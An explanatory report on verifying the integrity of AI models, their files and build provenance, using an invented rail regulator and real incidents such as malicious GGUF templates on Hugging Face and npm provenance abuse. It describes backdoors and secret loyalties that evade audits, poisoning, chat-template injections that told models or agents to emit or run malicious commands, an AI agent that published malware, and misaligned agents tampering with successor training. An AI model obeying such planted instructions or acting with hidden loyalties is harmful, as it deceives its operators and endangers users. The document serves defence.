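# Verifying the integrity of AI tools used in safety-critical analysis

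## What has to be trusted when an AI tool does part of an organisation's analysis?

Integrity verification means checking that nobody has secretly altered a computer system or the material it works on. For an AI tool, this covers the model, the software and machines that run it, and the documents people feed into it. The practice comes from ordinary information security, but it matters more now that organisations give AI tools some of the reading and sorting their analysts used to do. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Ernst & Young figures showing that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Much of that work is routine, but some of it informs decisions about whether a drug, a bridge or a train is safe.

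### Models, weights and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes text to follow it. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that programmers write line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how this works. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, a procedure runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights whenever the result is wrong. The final weights, a very long list of numbers, determine how the model responds to any input.

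Training comes in stages. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so few organisations attempt it. Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training on narrower material, such as a collection of radiology images. Because it also changes the weights, a fine-tuned model is a new file, often made by someone other than the original developer.

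The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that ordinary software keeps sensitive information in specific memory locations, whereas a model's knowledge is spread across all its weighted connections. This matters for security because nobody can find a planted behaviour by reading through the weights, the way an auditor can find a wrong formula in a spreadsheet.

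The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its context changes from one use to the next. The context consists of the standing instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data arrive through the same channel. An instruction inside a document that the model should only summarise reaches it in the same form as an instruction from its operator, and the model may follow it.

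### One request through a regulator's office

In an invented example, a national rail regulator receives more than a thousand incident reports a week, which drivers, fitters and station staff write in their own words. It wants to catch recurring brake faults on one type of train. The regulator has downloaded a model with published weights, paid a contractor to fine-tune it on ten years of past reports, and installed it on a rented server in a commercial data centre. It uses a larger commercial model, through an online service, for long technical bulletins from manufacturers.

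Suppose a driver reports that the brakes on the third coach were slow to release and gave off a smell.

1. The train operator files the report, and the office's software puts the text into a searchable document store, beside maintenance manuals and earlier reports.
2. On Monday an analyst asks the tool which types of train have had repeated brake faults in the past ninety days.
3. Search software picks out the passages in the store that best match the question.
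4. The software joins those passages to the standing instructions, the analyst's request and some notes from earlier sessions. Together they make up the context.
5. The server runs the model on this context and produces a ranked list of suspected faults, with report numbers.
6. An inspector reads the list, opens some of the reports behind it, and decides whether to order an inspection.

The inspector sees only what the tool flagged. A false alarm takes an afternoon to rule out, but a missed fault can go unnoticed until a train fails to stop, because nobody at the office has a reason to look for it. The inspector is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links reliance on AI tools to automation bias, the tendency to trust their output without enough scrutiny.

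The office is fictional, but real bodies do similar work. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes in its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) an internal tool that finds relevant or overlooked evidence in large datasets for its asset management team. The tool displays its working steps so that staff can check its sources. The regulator also plans to explore using AI to analyse industry submissions, to spot emerging risks and recurring issues earlier. The industry's own reporting system takes in around 70,000 accidents, incidents and precursor events a year, according to *Safe Insights*, an article from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). AI analyses each written account as the user enters it and suggests a suitable report template, and people validate the result.

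### What someone could alter

The regulator's office needs two lists of what it has to trust. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre publishes, divides an AI system's supply chain into data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. Vassilev and colleagues classify by what an attacker controls, so their list also includes the documents that enter the context at the time of use.

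| Component | In the regulator's office | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Web pages, books and code that the original developer collected | Anyone who publishes on the open web; buyers of lapsed web addresses that a dataset still lists; the developer's data staff |
| Original weights | The file the office downloaded | The developer's engineers; intruders at the developer or the download site |
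| Fine-tuning data and the resulting weights | Ten years of old reports, and the file the contractor delivered | The contractor; the staff who chose and labelled the reports |
| Files packaged with the model | Scripts that load the weights | Whoever assembles or uploads the package |
| Supporting software | Programs that convert documents, search the store and run the model | The programs' maintainers; anyone who steals a maintainer's account |
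| Server and chips | The rented machine, with its drivers and firmware | The data centre's administrators; hardware suppliers |
| Online service | The commercial model that summarises bulletins | The provider; intruders at the provider |
| Standing instructions | A page of text | The office's IT staff; the contractor; anyone with their passwords |
| Source documents | Incident reports, manuals and bulletins | The train operators, maintenance firms and manufacturers who write them |
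| Document store and saved memory | The searchable copies, and notes from earlier sessions | The office's administrators; anyone whose text the software saves |
| Output and logs | The ranked list, and the record of how it came about | Administrators of the system that displays and stores them |

Most of these people have access because the tool could not work without them, so few would have to break in. Some, such as people who wrote web pages used in the pre-training data, have no relationship with the office.

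### Integrity, and three ways to a wrong answer

Information security has long divided its aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. The office loses confidentiality if drivers' names leak from the store, and availability if the server is down on Monday morning. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise the system's behaviour. They argue that it gets the least attention of the three. Providers work to prevent outages because they lose revenue, and the research organisation RAND has a detailed framework for defending against the theft of weights, but there is no equivalent for integrity.

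Integrity does not imply accuracy. A model that nobody has touched since its release can misjudge brake reports every week.

Tampering and poisoning are two of the three kinds of explanation when the list omits a real fault. Tampering is an unauthorised change to the legitimate version of the model, its software or its context, such as when an administrator swaps the weights file or deletes a line from the standing instructions. Poisoning means planting material in training data, or in a store the model reads from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoner may not need any unauthorised access. For example, a manufacturer could hide an instruction to the model in a technical bulletin that it is expected to send to the regulator.

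The third explanation is unintentional error. Perhaps fitters at one depot write "sticking" where everyone else writes "dragging", and the fine-tuning data included too few of their reports. The NCSC guidance lists low-quality and biased data among the risks but classes them as unintentional, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that no adversary caused from their taxonomy. The inspector can't make this distinction as easily, because a missing fault looks the same on the list whichever explanation is true. Most integrity checks therefore examine files, records and machines as well as answers.

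### Digests, signatures and backdoors

The simplest of those checks compares files. A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its digest. Changing one weight among billions changes the digest. Some different files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than possible digests, but nobody has a practical way to find such a pair for a modern hash function. The office can therefore compute the digest of its downloaded file and compare it with the one the developer announced.

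An intruder who replaces the file on a download site may also be able to replace the digest beside it. A digital signature lets users check who approved the digest. The developer produces the signature from the digest and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved that digest. If the file or the signature changes afterwards, the check fails.

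Both techniques are limited because, according to the NCSC guidance, such a check "only verifies integrity against the source", so it does not detect changes made before publication. Such changes can include a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a random string or a feature of the situation, such as signs that the model is working on government software. In the regulator's office it could be a supplier's name, so that the tool reports brake faults properly for every manufacturer but one. The model would appear normal in tests that did not include that name. If the backdoor was already in the file when the developer signed it, the digest will match and the signature will be valid.

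### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotaging a model and subverting it. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion embeds behaviour that serves the attacker's interests. If a tool that checks for brake faults is sabotaged, it misses faults of every kind, whereas a subverted tool misses only those the attacker wants missed and otherwise works as well as before.

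They regard sabotage as relatively easy to detect, since monitoring and standard tests of ability should reveal the drop in performance. This is plausible for a large developer, which records test results throughout training, but less so for a small office whose only measure of the tool is the inspectors' impression of it. The NCSC guidance adds that a comparison against historical data is worthless if someone has corrupted that data as well. Little is known about how often sabotage happens. Banerjee suggests in a separate essay that the scarcity of known successes may be survivorship bias, as victims dislike publicity and attackers have no reason to advertise.

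Banerjee and Aarne describe three grades of subversion. Systematic ideological bias is the least worrying, because it appears in every relevant answer and an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions. Backdoors are already feasible, and they are harder to find because they can stay inactive during testing. The most worrying are sophisticated secret loyalties, where a model schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, though they thought it might become possible soon.

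Simpler forms of secret loyalty already exist. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built to have narrow secret loyalties, which it places between a backdoor with one fixed trigger and a full loyalty that operates in many circumstances. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into models with public weights, and that these loyalties evade audits that examine only the model's answers. None of this amounts to autonomous scheming, but a tool could be lenient towards one manufacturer without it, and that alone would be a serious problem for a rail regulator.

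### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank the likely attackers by motive, skill and resources. They put nation-states first, because nation-states have strategic reasons to attack, large budgets and a record of comparable operations, including Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Fear of exposure and retaliation holds them back somewhat, as does a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws to exploit.

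An attack by an insider is moderately likely. The threat of prison deters insiders, but they already have access and know where monitoring is weak. The two main routes of attack are poisoning pre-training data and poisoning fine-tuning data. An outsider can attempt the first by planting text on the public web and hoping it survives filtering. There is so much pre-training data that even a very accurate filter lets some poisoned text through. The second usually requires an insider, because most fine-tuning data is private. An insider can also study the filters first and may face less vetting. For the regulator, insiders include the contractor's staff. Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

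Terrorist organisations are also rated moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed because their budgets and skills limit them to crude poisoning of public data. Misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, are considered a future threat. The particular concern is that such a system would tamper with its successor's training while helping to build it. Financially motivated criminals are left out of the ranking because ransomware and data theft pay better and require less skill.

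This ranking concerns the most advanced models and American national security, so it only partly applies to a regulator's office. Poisoning a leading model to hide one brake defect would take far too much work, but slipping a misleading passage into the document store would take much less. A manufacturer facing a costly recall also has a financial motive that the comparison with ransomware leaves out. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Banerjee and Aarne mention the case as a warning about executives without accountability, but it is also a precedent for a company using software to deceive its regulator for financial gain. An organisation listing its own attackers should start with whoever gains if its analysis is wrong.

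Banerjee and Aarne conclude that no single method provides complete protection. Each check tests one narrow thing, and passing it is no evidence about what the other checks cover. Suppose the digest of the office's downloaded file matches the developer's. The office then knows that it holds the file the developer released. It does not know whether someone poisoned the developer's training data, whether the server in the data centre is running that file this Monday, or whether the reports in the store are the ones the train operators sent. A chain of custody, a documented account of who held each report and what they did to it, could settle the last of these but not the other two.

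## Is this model file the one its publisher released?

A digest covers one file, but a published model usually consists of several. Besides the weights, it includes configuration files, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model works on) and often a chat template (a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads). Altering any of these can change how the model behaves, so checking the weights alone is not enough.

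### Signing a folder of files

OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, is an open format for signing the whole folder at once. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, formalised it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts, which work together like this:

1. The publisher's signing software runs each file through a hash function and gets one digest per file.
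2. It writes the file names and digests into a list, the manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.
4. A user who has downloaded the folder checks the signature on the manifest.
5. The user's software computes the digests again from the files on the user's own disk.
6. It compares them with the digests in the manifest, and the user loads the model only if they all match.

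The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends the format. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises users to verify the files right after downloading them and again just before loading them, since somebody could alter them on the disk in between. If the folder holds the same model in several file formats, a user who needs only one can verify just the files for that format.

### One changed file out of three

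Suppose the rail regulator's office downloads a model that consists of three files. An intruder at the download site has added a line to the chat template, telling the model to treat slow brake release as routine wear. The office runs the check and gets this result. (The digests are invented and shortened; a real SHA-256 digest has 64 characters.)

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the office's copy | Result |
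|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e…a904 | 7c1e…a904 | Match |
| Configuration | 02bd…5f3e | 02bd…5f3e | Match |
| Chat template | e58a…11c7 | 94f0…d26b | No match |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the intruder did not change the manifest. Verification fails because one file's digest differs from the one in the manifest, so the office does not load the model. The office knows which file changed, but not who changed it or how.

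Editing the manifest to match would have invalidated the publisher's signature, and signing the edited manifest with another key would have produced a valid signature from the wrong person. The office therefore has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept.

A missing file also makes the check fail. In an example from Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), someone signs the folder containing a small IBM model and then deletes its configuration file, and the tool reports a signature mismatch. Red Hat also explains that signing each file separately would be weaker, because users could mix validly signed files from different releases and nothing would show that the publisher never meant them to work together.

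Many publishers sign only part of the model folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because the signature often doesn't cover templates and other auxiliary files. Signing the whole release and verifying the signature when the model runs prevents the attack by construction, but this is rare on open model hubs, where people expect to edit templates freely.

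### How the office knows who signed

Traditionally, a publisher signs every release with the same private key. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, just before publication, and customers verify the signature with a public certificate they download from NVIDIA. This method is simple, but the publisher has to guard the private key for as long as customers trust signatures made with it. Anyone who copies the key can sign whatever they like, and the publisher may never find out.

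Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The publisher signs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated build system presents its own identity. The signing software creates a new key, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest and then deletes the secret key, so it can't be stolen later.

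The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public list that Sigstore only adds to. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest represents the whole list. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, that final digest changes. Each signer can also get a short proof from the log that an entry is in it. The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone checks it, so the user needs the log entry to show that the signing happened while the certificate was still valid.

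The log also exposes misuse. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model in the company's name. The signing event would appear in the public log, where the company could see it. Google goes further, arguing that the log rules out showing different versions of a model to different users. That seems a little strong, since somebody would still have to check the log to notice a second version. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing tool, tells publishers to monitor the log for their own identity. If nobody does, the log is mainly useful for investigating misuse afterwards.

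With Sigstore, someone who steals a login token should be able to sign files for only about ten minutes. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that removed this limit. Two design choices, each harmless alone, combined so that an expired certificate could be used to approve new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The model-signing tool builds on Sigstore's Python library, which was one of the libraries they fixed, so an office that verifies models this way should check that it has the update.

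### How long the check takes

Nearly all the time goes into hashing. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured this on GPT2-XL, an older 8.6-gigabyte language model with 1.6 billion weights. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. The paper's own system divides the model into blocks and hashes them in parallel on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually runs the model. Its fastest standard configuration was 11 to 269 times quicker than the ordinary processor, depending on the model and hash function. Signing the resulting digest took about nine milliseconds.

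At the slowest rate in that test, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate "several minutes" for a model of that size. Elsewhere they estimate that 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. These figures are all estimates, and the actual time depends on the processor and the hash function.

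Slow hashing would not be a problem for the regulator's office, which could verify its model before staff arrive on Monday. A large provider that starts new servers all day has more reason to skip the check, and Gan and Ghodsi worry that the delay forces people to choose between speed and security.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in NGC since March 2025, and says it was the first major hub to offer this. The catalogue marks each one with a "Signed" badge, but relying on the badge means trusting the website. Checking the downloaded files requires running the verification tool.

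OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. Model authors would not have to learn anything new, and users could tell Meta's account from an imitation. The case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS but also calls the work an experiment, so the listing is weak evidence that signatures are routine on Kaggle.

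Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models, is the large gap in model signing. In April 2025 Red Hat was still asking readers to imagine signing built into the site, and in August 2026 *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* found that complete signing was still rare on open hubs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Nvidia already signs its own models and might extend the practice to the site, but the purchase is not evidence that it will.

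### Converted copies

Even when a developer signs a model, people who run it on their own machines often use a different file. They download a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A third party has usually made this copy. The conversion changes every digest, so the developer's signature no longer applies.

Whoever converts the model could sign the new file, but the signature would only prove who made it, and a dishonest converter could sign a backdoored copy. A stronger check is to repeat the conversion from the developer's weights and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for converted models. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion.

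The missing item was always the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for decimal arithmetic. These can cause slight differences in rounding that change the stored weights. GGUF has no field for this information, so the score of zero partly reflects the test's design and does not mean that the files are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common format. After they supplied two missing details, the arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact conversion recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

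Fine-tuning also invalidates the original signature, so the regulator's contractor should verify the developer's signature before training and sign the new model afterwards. The office then has to trust the contractor for everything that happened in between, unless it has a provenance record (a signed statement of how the contractor built the model).

### Files that run code

Some model files are dangerous to open. A pickle file, which stores data from a Python program, can contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file. An attacker who controls such a file can take over the machine before the model is used. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that an organisation might add to its signature check.

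Safetensors is the main alternative. Hugging Face developed the format in 2022, and it became the default in 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A Safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how they are arranged, but no executable code.

The rest of the folder can still contain code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a case the security company JFrog found on 24 November 2026. An AI agent had published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model, but the folder contained software for stealing passwords. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's scripts, so loading the model with permission to run outside code would have started them before the computer read any weights. Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

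A GGUF file contains the weights, the settings and usually the chat template. The programs that run GGUF models on a personal computer process the template in a restricted environment, so the template cannot take control of the machine directly. But it can add instructions to the conversation that never appear in the chat window. GGUF files can also carry hidden data after the weights, because the software reads only the parts that the file's header points to. The Safetensors loader rejects files with such extra data.

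### The Malspark scan

Attackers used both features of GGUF in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

Düzgün's title overstates the harm. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Five models in more than three million is also a very low rate, but Malspark looked for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the models, and that method cannot find a backdoor in the weights.

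An account called Mir2k published two of the models, on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer, hidden after the weights. The templates were clean at first, and the models worked normally. On 26 November the account replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would release the trojan if the user copied and ran it. Loading the file alone did not release it. People who had downloaded the earlier version had the trojan on their disks, but not the instruction that produced the command.

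The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on these files. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face checks only files under two gigabytes for viruses, which excludes many models. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

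### What signatures and pinning would have caught

A signature check that accepted any valid signature would have stopped none of this, because Mir2k controlled the account and could have signed both the clean template and the harmful one. A rule to accept only signatures from chosen publishers would have blocked all five models, since neither account belonged to a known developer. But it would also block most of the legitimate third-party conversions that people use, so it is easier for a regulator to adopt than for a hobbyist.

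Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a file, identified by its digest. An office that downloaded a Mir2k model on 24 November and pinned it would have rejected the replacement two days later, so the model would never have shown the harmful command. The approved file would still have contained the trojan. An office that first downloaded the model on 27 November would have pinned the harmful replacement.

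In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) explains the difference for ordinary software: a pinned digest shows that a file has not changed since the user chose it, but cannot show that it was right in the first place. Pinning is still worthwhile because users must then decide whether to accept each update. KIberblick recommends recording the digest of each version that staff have checked, distributing that exact file within the organisation, and checking any new version before switching to it.

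Digests can also help find files already known to be harmful. KIberblick took a model's digest from its listing on Ollama, another download service, and compared it with those in Malspark's report, without downloading the model. The digest matched one of the timdedid files, although the model had a different name. The model's page showed 173 downloads, and the file was still available on 29 November.

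### When a valid signature misleads

A signature cannot reveal changes made before signing, so Google's case for signing models assumes that nobody has compromised the developer's training systems. CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. This shortens the period in which tampering goes unnoticed.

A signature is also only as trustworthy as the control over the signing identity. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a software download service signs whatever its users upload, a release uploaded with a stolen password or token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Automatic signing of the kind Kaggle tested has a similar weakness, since anyone who takes over a publisher's account could upload a model and have the hub sign it.

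In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software. Their first releases came from the project's own automated release process and carried valid signed statements of origin. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had none. This difference helped investigators sort the releases, but a user who checked only for a valid statement would have accepted the first batch.

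A signature on last year's model remains valid after the publisher has fixed a fault in it, so an intruder at a download site could offer the outdated version and it would pass the signature check. Nesbitt describes The Update Framework, a system for distributing software safely, which prevents this with version numbers that can only go up and signed statements that expire. Without something similar, the office needs to check the signature and also ask the publisher which version is current.

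Finally, the check applies to files on a disk, but the model runs from memory. Spoczynski and Melara point out that the main processor usually hashes the weights and then passes them to a graphics processor, which leaves a gap between the check and the use. If someone alters the weights in that gap or while the model is running, the signed files stay the same, so verifying them again would still report a match.

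## What does a record of how a model was built prove?

A contractor's signature on the model files it delivers doesn't show the rail regulator which base model the contractor fine-tuned, which incident reports it used for training, or whether someone altered the training script beforehand. A provenance record is a signed statement of these things. Most experience with such records comes from ordinary software, where many developers already publish them and attackers have found ways around them.

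The main specification is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), from the Open Source Security Foundation. It treats a build as a process that takes in source code and other files and produces new files. The build runs on a build platform such as GitHub Actions, which carries out scripted steps when developers change their code. Fine-tuning fits this description of a build because it takes in base weights, data and a training script and produces new weights. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller noted in *Atlas* (2025) that SLSA was beginning to see some use for fine-tuning.

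### What the record contains

If the contractor fine-tuned the model on a build platform, the record would look roughly like this. The entries are invented, but SLSA defines the fields.

| Field | Entry for the regulator's model |
|---|---|
| Output | Digest of the fine-tuned weights |
| Build platform | The cloud service that ran the training |
| Build type | The template for a fine-tuning run |
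| External parameters | The contractor's code repository, the branch called "main", and the settings file |
| Dependencies | Digests of the base model, the incident reports and the training software |
| Run details | Run number, start time and finish time |

A branch is a separate line of work within a code repository. Developers usually keep the official version on one branch, often called "main", and try out changes on others.

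The external parameters come from whoever starts the build, so users have to check them. The platform can also record its own internal settings, which users don't need to check because they already trust the platform. The list of dependencies is the weak part of the record, because SLSA requires only a "best effort" at completeness, even at its highest level. If the training script downloads another dataset halfway through, the record may omit it. This matters more for a model than for most programs, because a model's behaviour depends so much on its data.

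### Who signs it, and what the levels add

A contractor who wrote its own record could put anything in it. SLSA therefore requires the build platform, from Build Level 2 upwards, to generate and sign the record using a part of the system that its customers do not control. The build may still supply the digest of the output file, but an attacker gains nothing by supplying a false one. If a build from the attacker's repository supplies the digest of the contractor's genuine file, the record still lists the attacker's repository, and anyone who checks that field will reject the record.

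| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record exists, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version; forging the record is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Changes to the file or the record after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

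Level 3 does not protect against the platform's own administrators, so users have to decide which platforms to trust. A level also applies to only one build, so the contractor's model could reach Level 3 even if the base model had no record.

### Checking the record against a policy

The specification warns that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". For the regulator's office, an inspection would go like this:

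1. The office's software checks that the signature comes from a platform on its approved list, and looks up the highest level at which the office trusts that platform.
2. It computes the digest of the delivered weights and compares it with the digest in the record.
3. It compares the repository, the build type and the external parameters with the values the office expects. An unfamiliar parameter makes the check fail.
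4. If the office wants to go further back, the software repeats these steps for the base model and the other dependencies.

The office needs to know the expected values in advance. The contractor could state them in the contract, which is probably the best arrangement for a regulator with one supplier. SLSA also allows "trust on first use", where a user accepts the first release and investigates if the values later change. This is convenient for someone who installs hundreds of packages, but, like pinning, it doesn't help if the first release was bad.

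A download site can run the same checks when a developer uploads a file, which protects everyone who uses the site. Users who check again after downloading can also detect a change made on the site itself.

### Miasma

On 1 June 2026 an attacker published malware through the real build system of the software company Red Hat, and the malware came with valid SLSA provenance. The attack, which the security company Wiz named Miasma, affected JavaScript libraries for web pages. Red Hat distributed these packages through npm, the main public site for such code. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) counts at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 downloads a week combined, and Microsoft (2026) counts more than 90 malicious versions.

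BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs what happened:

1. The attacker gained control of a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, where the company keeps the code.
2. The account could not push changes straight to the main branch, because Red Hat required a review first. The attacker created temporary branches instead and put a counterfeit release script on each, with the same file name as the real one.
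3. GitHub ran the script automatically and issued it a token, a short-lived proof of which repository and script were running.
4. npm compared the organisation, the repository and the script's file name with its settings. They matched, so npm accepted the packages. It did not check the branch or the contents of the script.
5. The publishing process created a provenance record and signed it through Sigstore, as it would for any release.

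Installing an affected package started a program that stole passwords and access keys and tried to spread to other packages. The attacker worked in bursts for about nine and a half hours. Late in the day, the attacker also used the stolen account to plant code on other branches. That code would run when a developer opened the project in an editor or an AI coding agent, and removing packages from npm had no effect on it.

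Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that the attacker used a compromised GitHub account. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got into the employee's account. BoostSecurity suspects malware on the employee's computer, and Tenable reports that a monitoring firm had detected a Red Hat employee's GitHub credential and session cookie. By 3 June, Red Hat had removed the malicious versions, and its preliminary finding was that customers did not need to do anything. While the packages were compromised, it had released no new version of the product that uses them.

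### What the record truthfully attested

The provenance for one of the malicious packages is still in Sigstore's public log. It lists the repository (RedHatInsights/frontend-components), the script's file name, the exact version of the code, and the branch (oidc-61fff775), which existed for about a second.

All of these entries are true. The package came from Red Hat's repository, and GitHub built it from that branch. But the record included no statement that anyone at Red Hat had reviewed the code or meant to release it. Users who checked only for valid provenance from the right repository assumed that someone had.

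A stricter policy would have stopped these packages. SLSA 1.2 already lists "build from unofficial branch or tag" as a threat and recommends rejecting any package whose code does not come from an expected branch. BoostSecurity gives users the same advice and recommends that publishers use a GitHub setting that allows releases only from protected branches. It could not see Red Hat's configuration, but infers that Red Hat had not required this setting because publishing from temporary branches worked.

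This defends provenance well as a technique, but less well as people use it. The safe setting was optional, and few users know the correct release branch for every package they install. npm could check the branch for all of them at once, and BoostSecurity wants package sites to let maintainers specify it. BoostSecurity also notes that if a project has only one maintainer, whoever steals that person's account can change the main branch too.

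### When the branch is correct

An attack three weeks earlier shows where a branch policy fails. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source web project. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral. The attackers had planted code in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release process shared with less trusted jobs. When the real release process ran, the planted code took the process's token from memory and published the packages. Their provenance named the right repository and script, and the main branch.

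In its reply to the attack, SLSA (2026) explains that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, not Level 3 as several reports said of these packages, and that a Level 3 platform would have kept the cache of one build separate from the next. That is a fair answer about this attack, but the project also concedes that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted build, no policy applied to the record can undo the damage.

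Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. Standard SLSA tools do not check whether a run succeeded, but an alert for this mismatch could have exposed the attack within minutes.

SLSA 1.2 added a Source Track, a set of levels for how developers change code before a build. Its records cover whether branch protection was active, whether a change went through the required review, and who took part. A policy that requires both build and source records makes a stolen account less useful to an attacker, who must also get past review.

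Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports a similar attack in August, in which ten malicious versions of another package all had valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another in September. None of these cases involved a poisoned model, but a contractor that fine-tunes models on the same platforms is exposed to the same kind of theft. The regulator should specify the branch and the script in its policy and ask which build level the contractor's platform actually meets.

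### Following a model from data to deployment

A record of one build leaves out most of a model's history. Someone collects and cleans the data, someone trains the model, someone tests it and someone installs it, often at different companies. Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, links the records of all these stages. At each stage it works as follows:

1. Atlas computes a digest of every file going in. A verification service checks the digests against known good values and looks up how earlier stages produced the files.
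2. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates it from the rest of the machine.
3. Atlas records the settings and the changes to the data or weights, and signs the record with a key generated inside that environment.
4. The new record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain.
5. Atlas submits the record to a transparency log built on Sigstore's.

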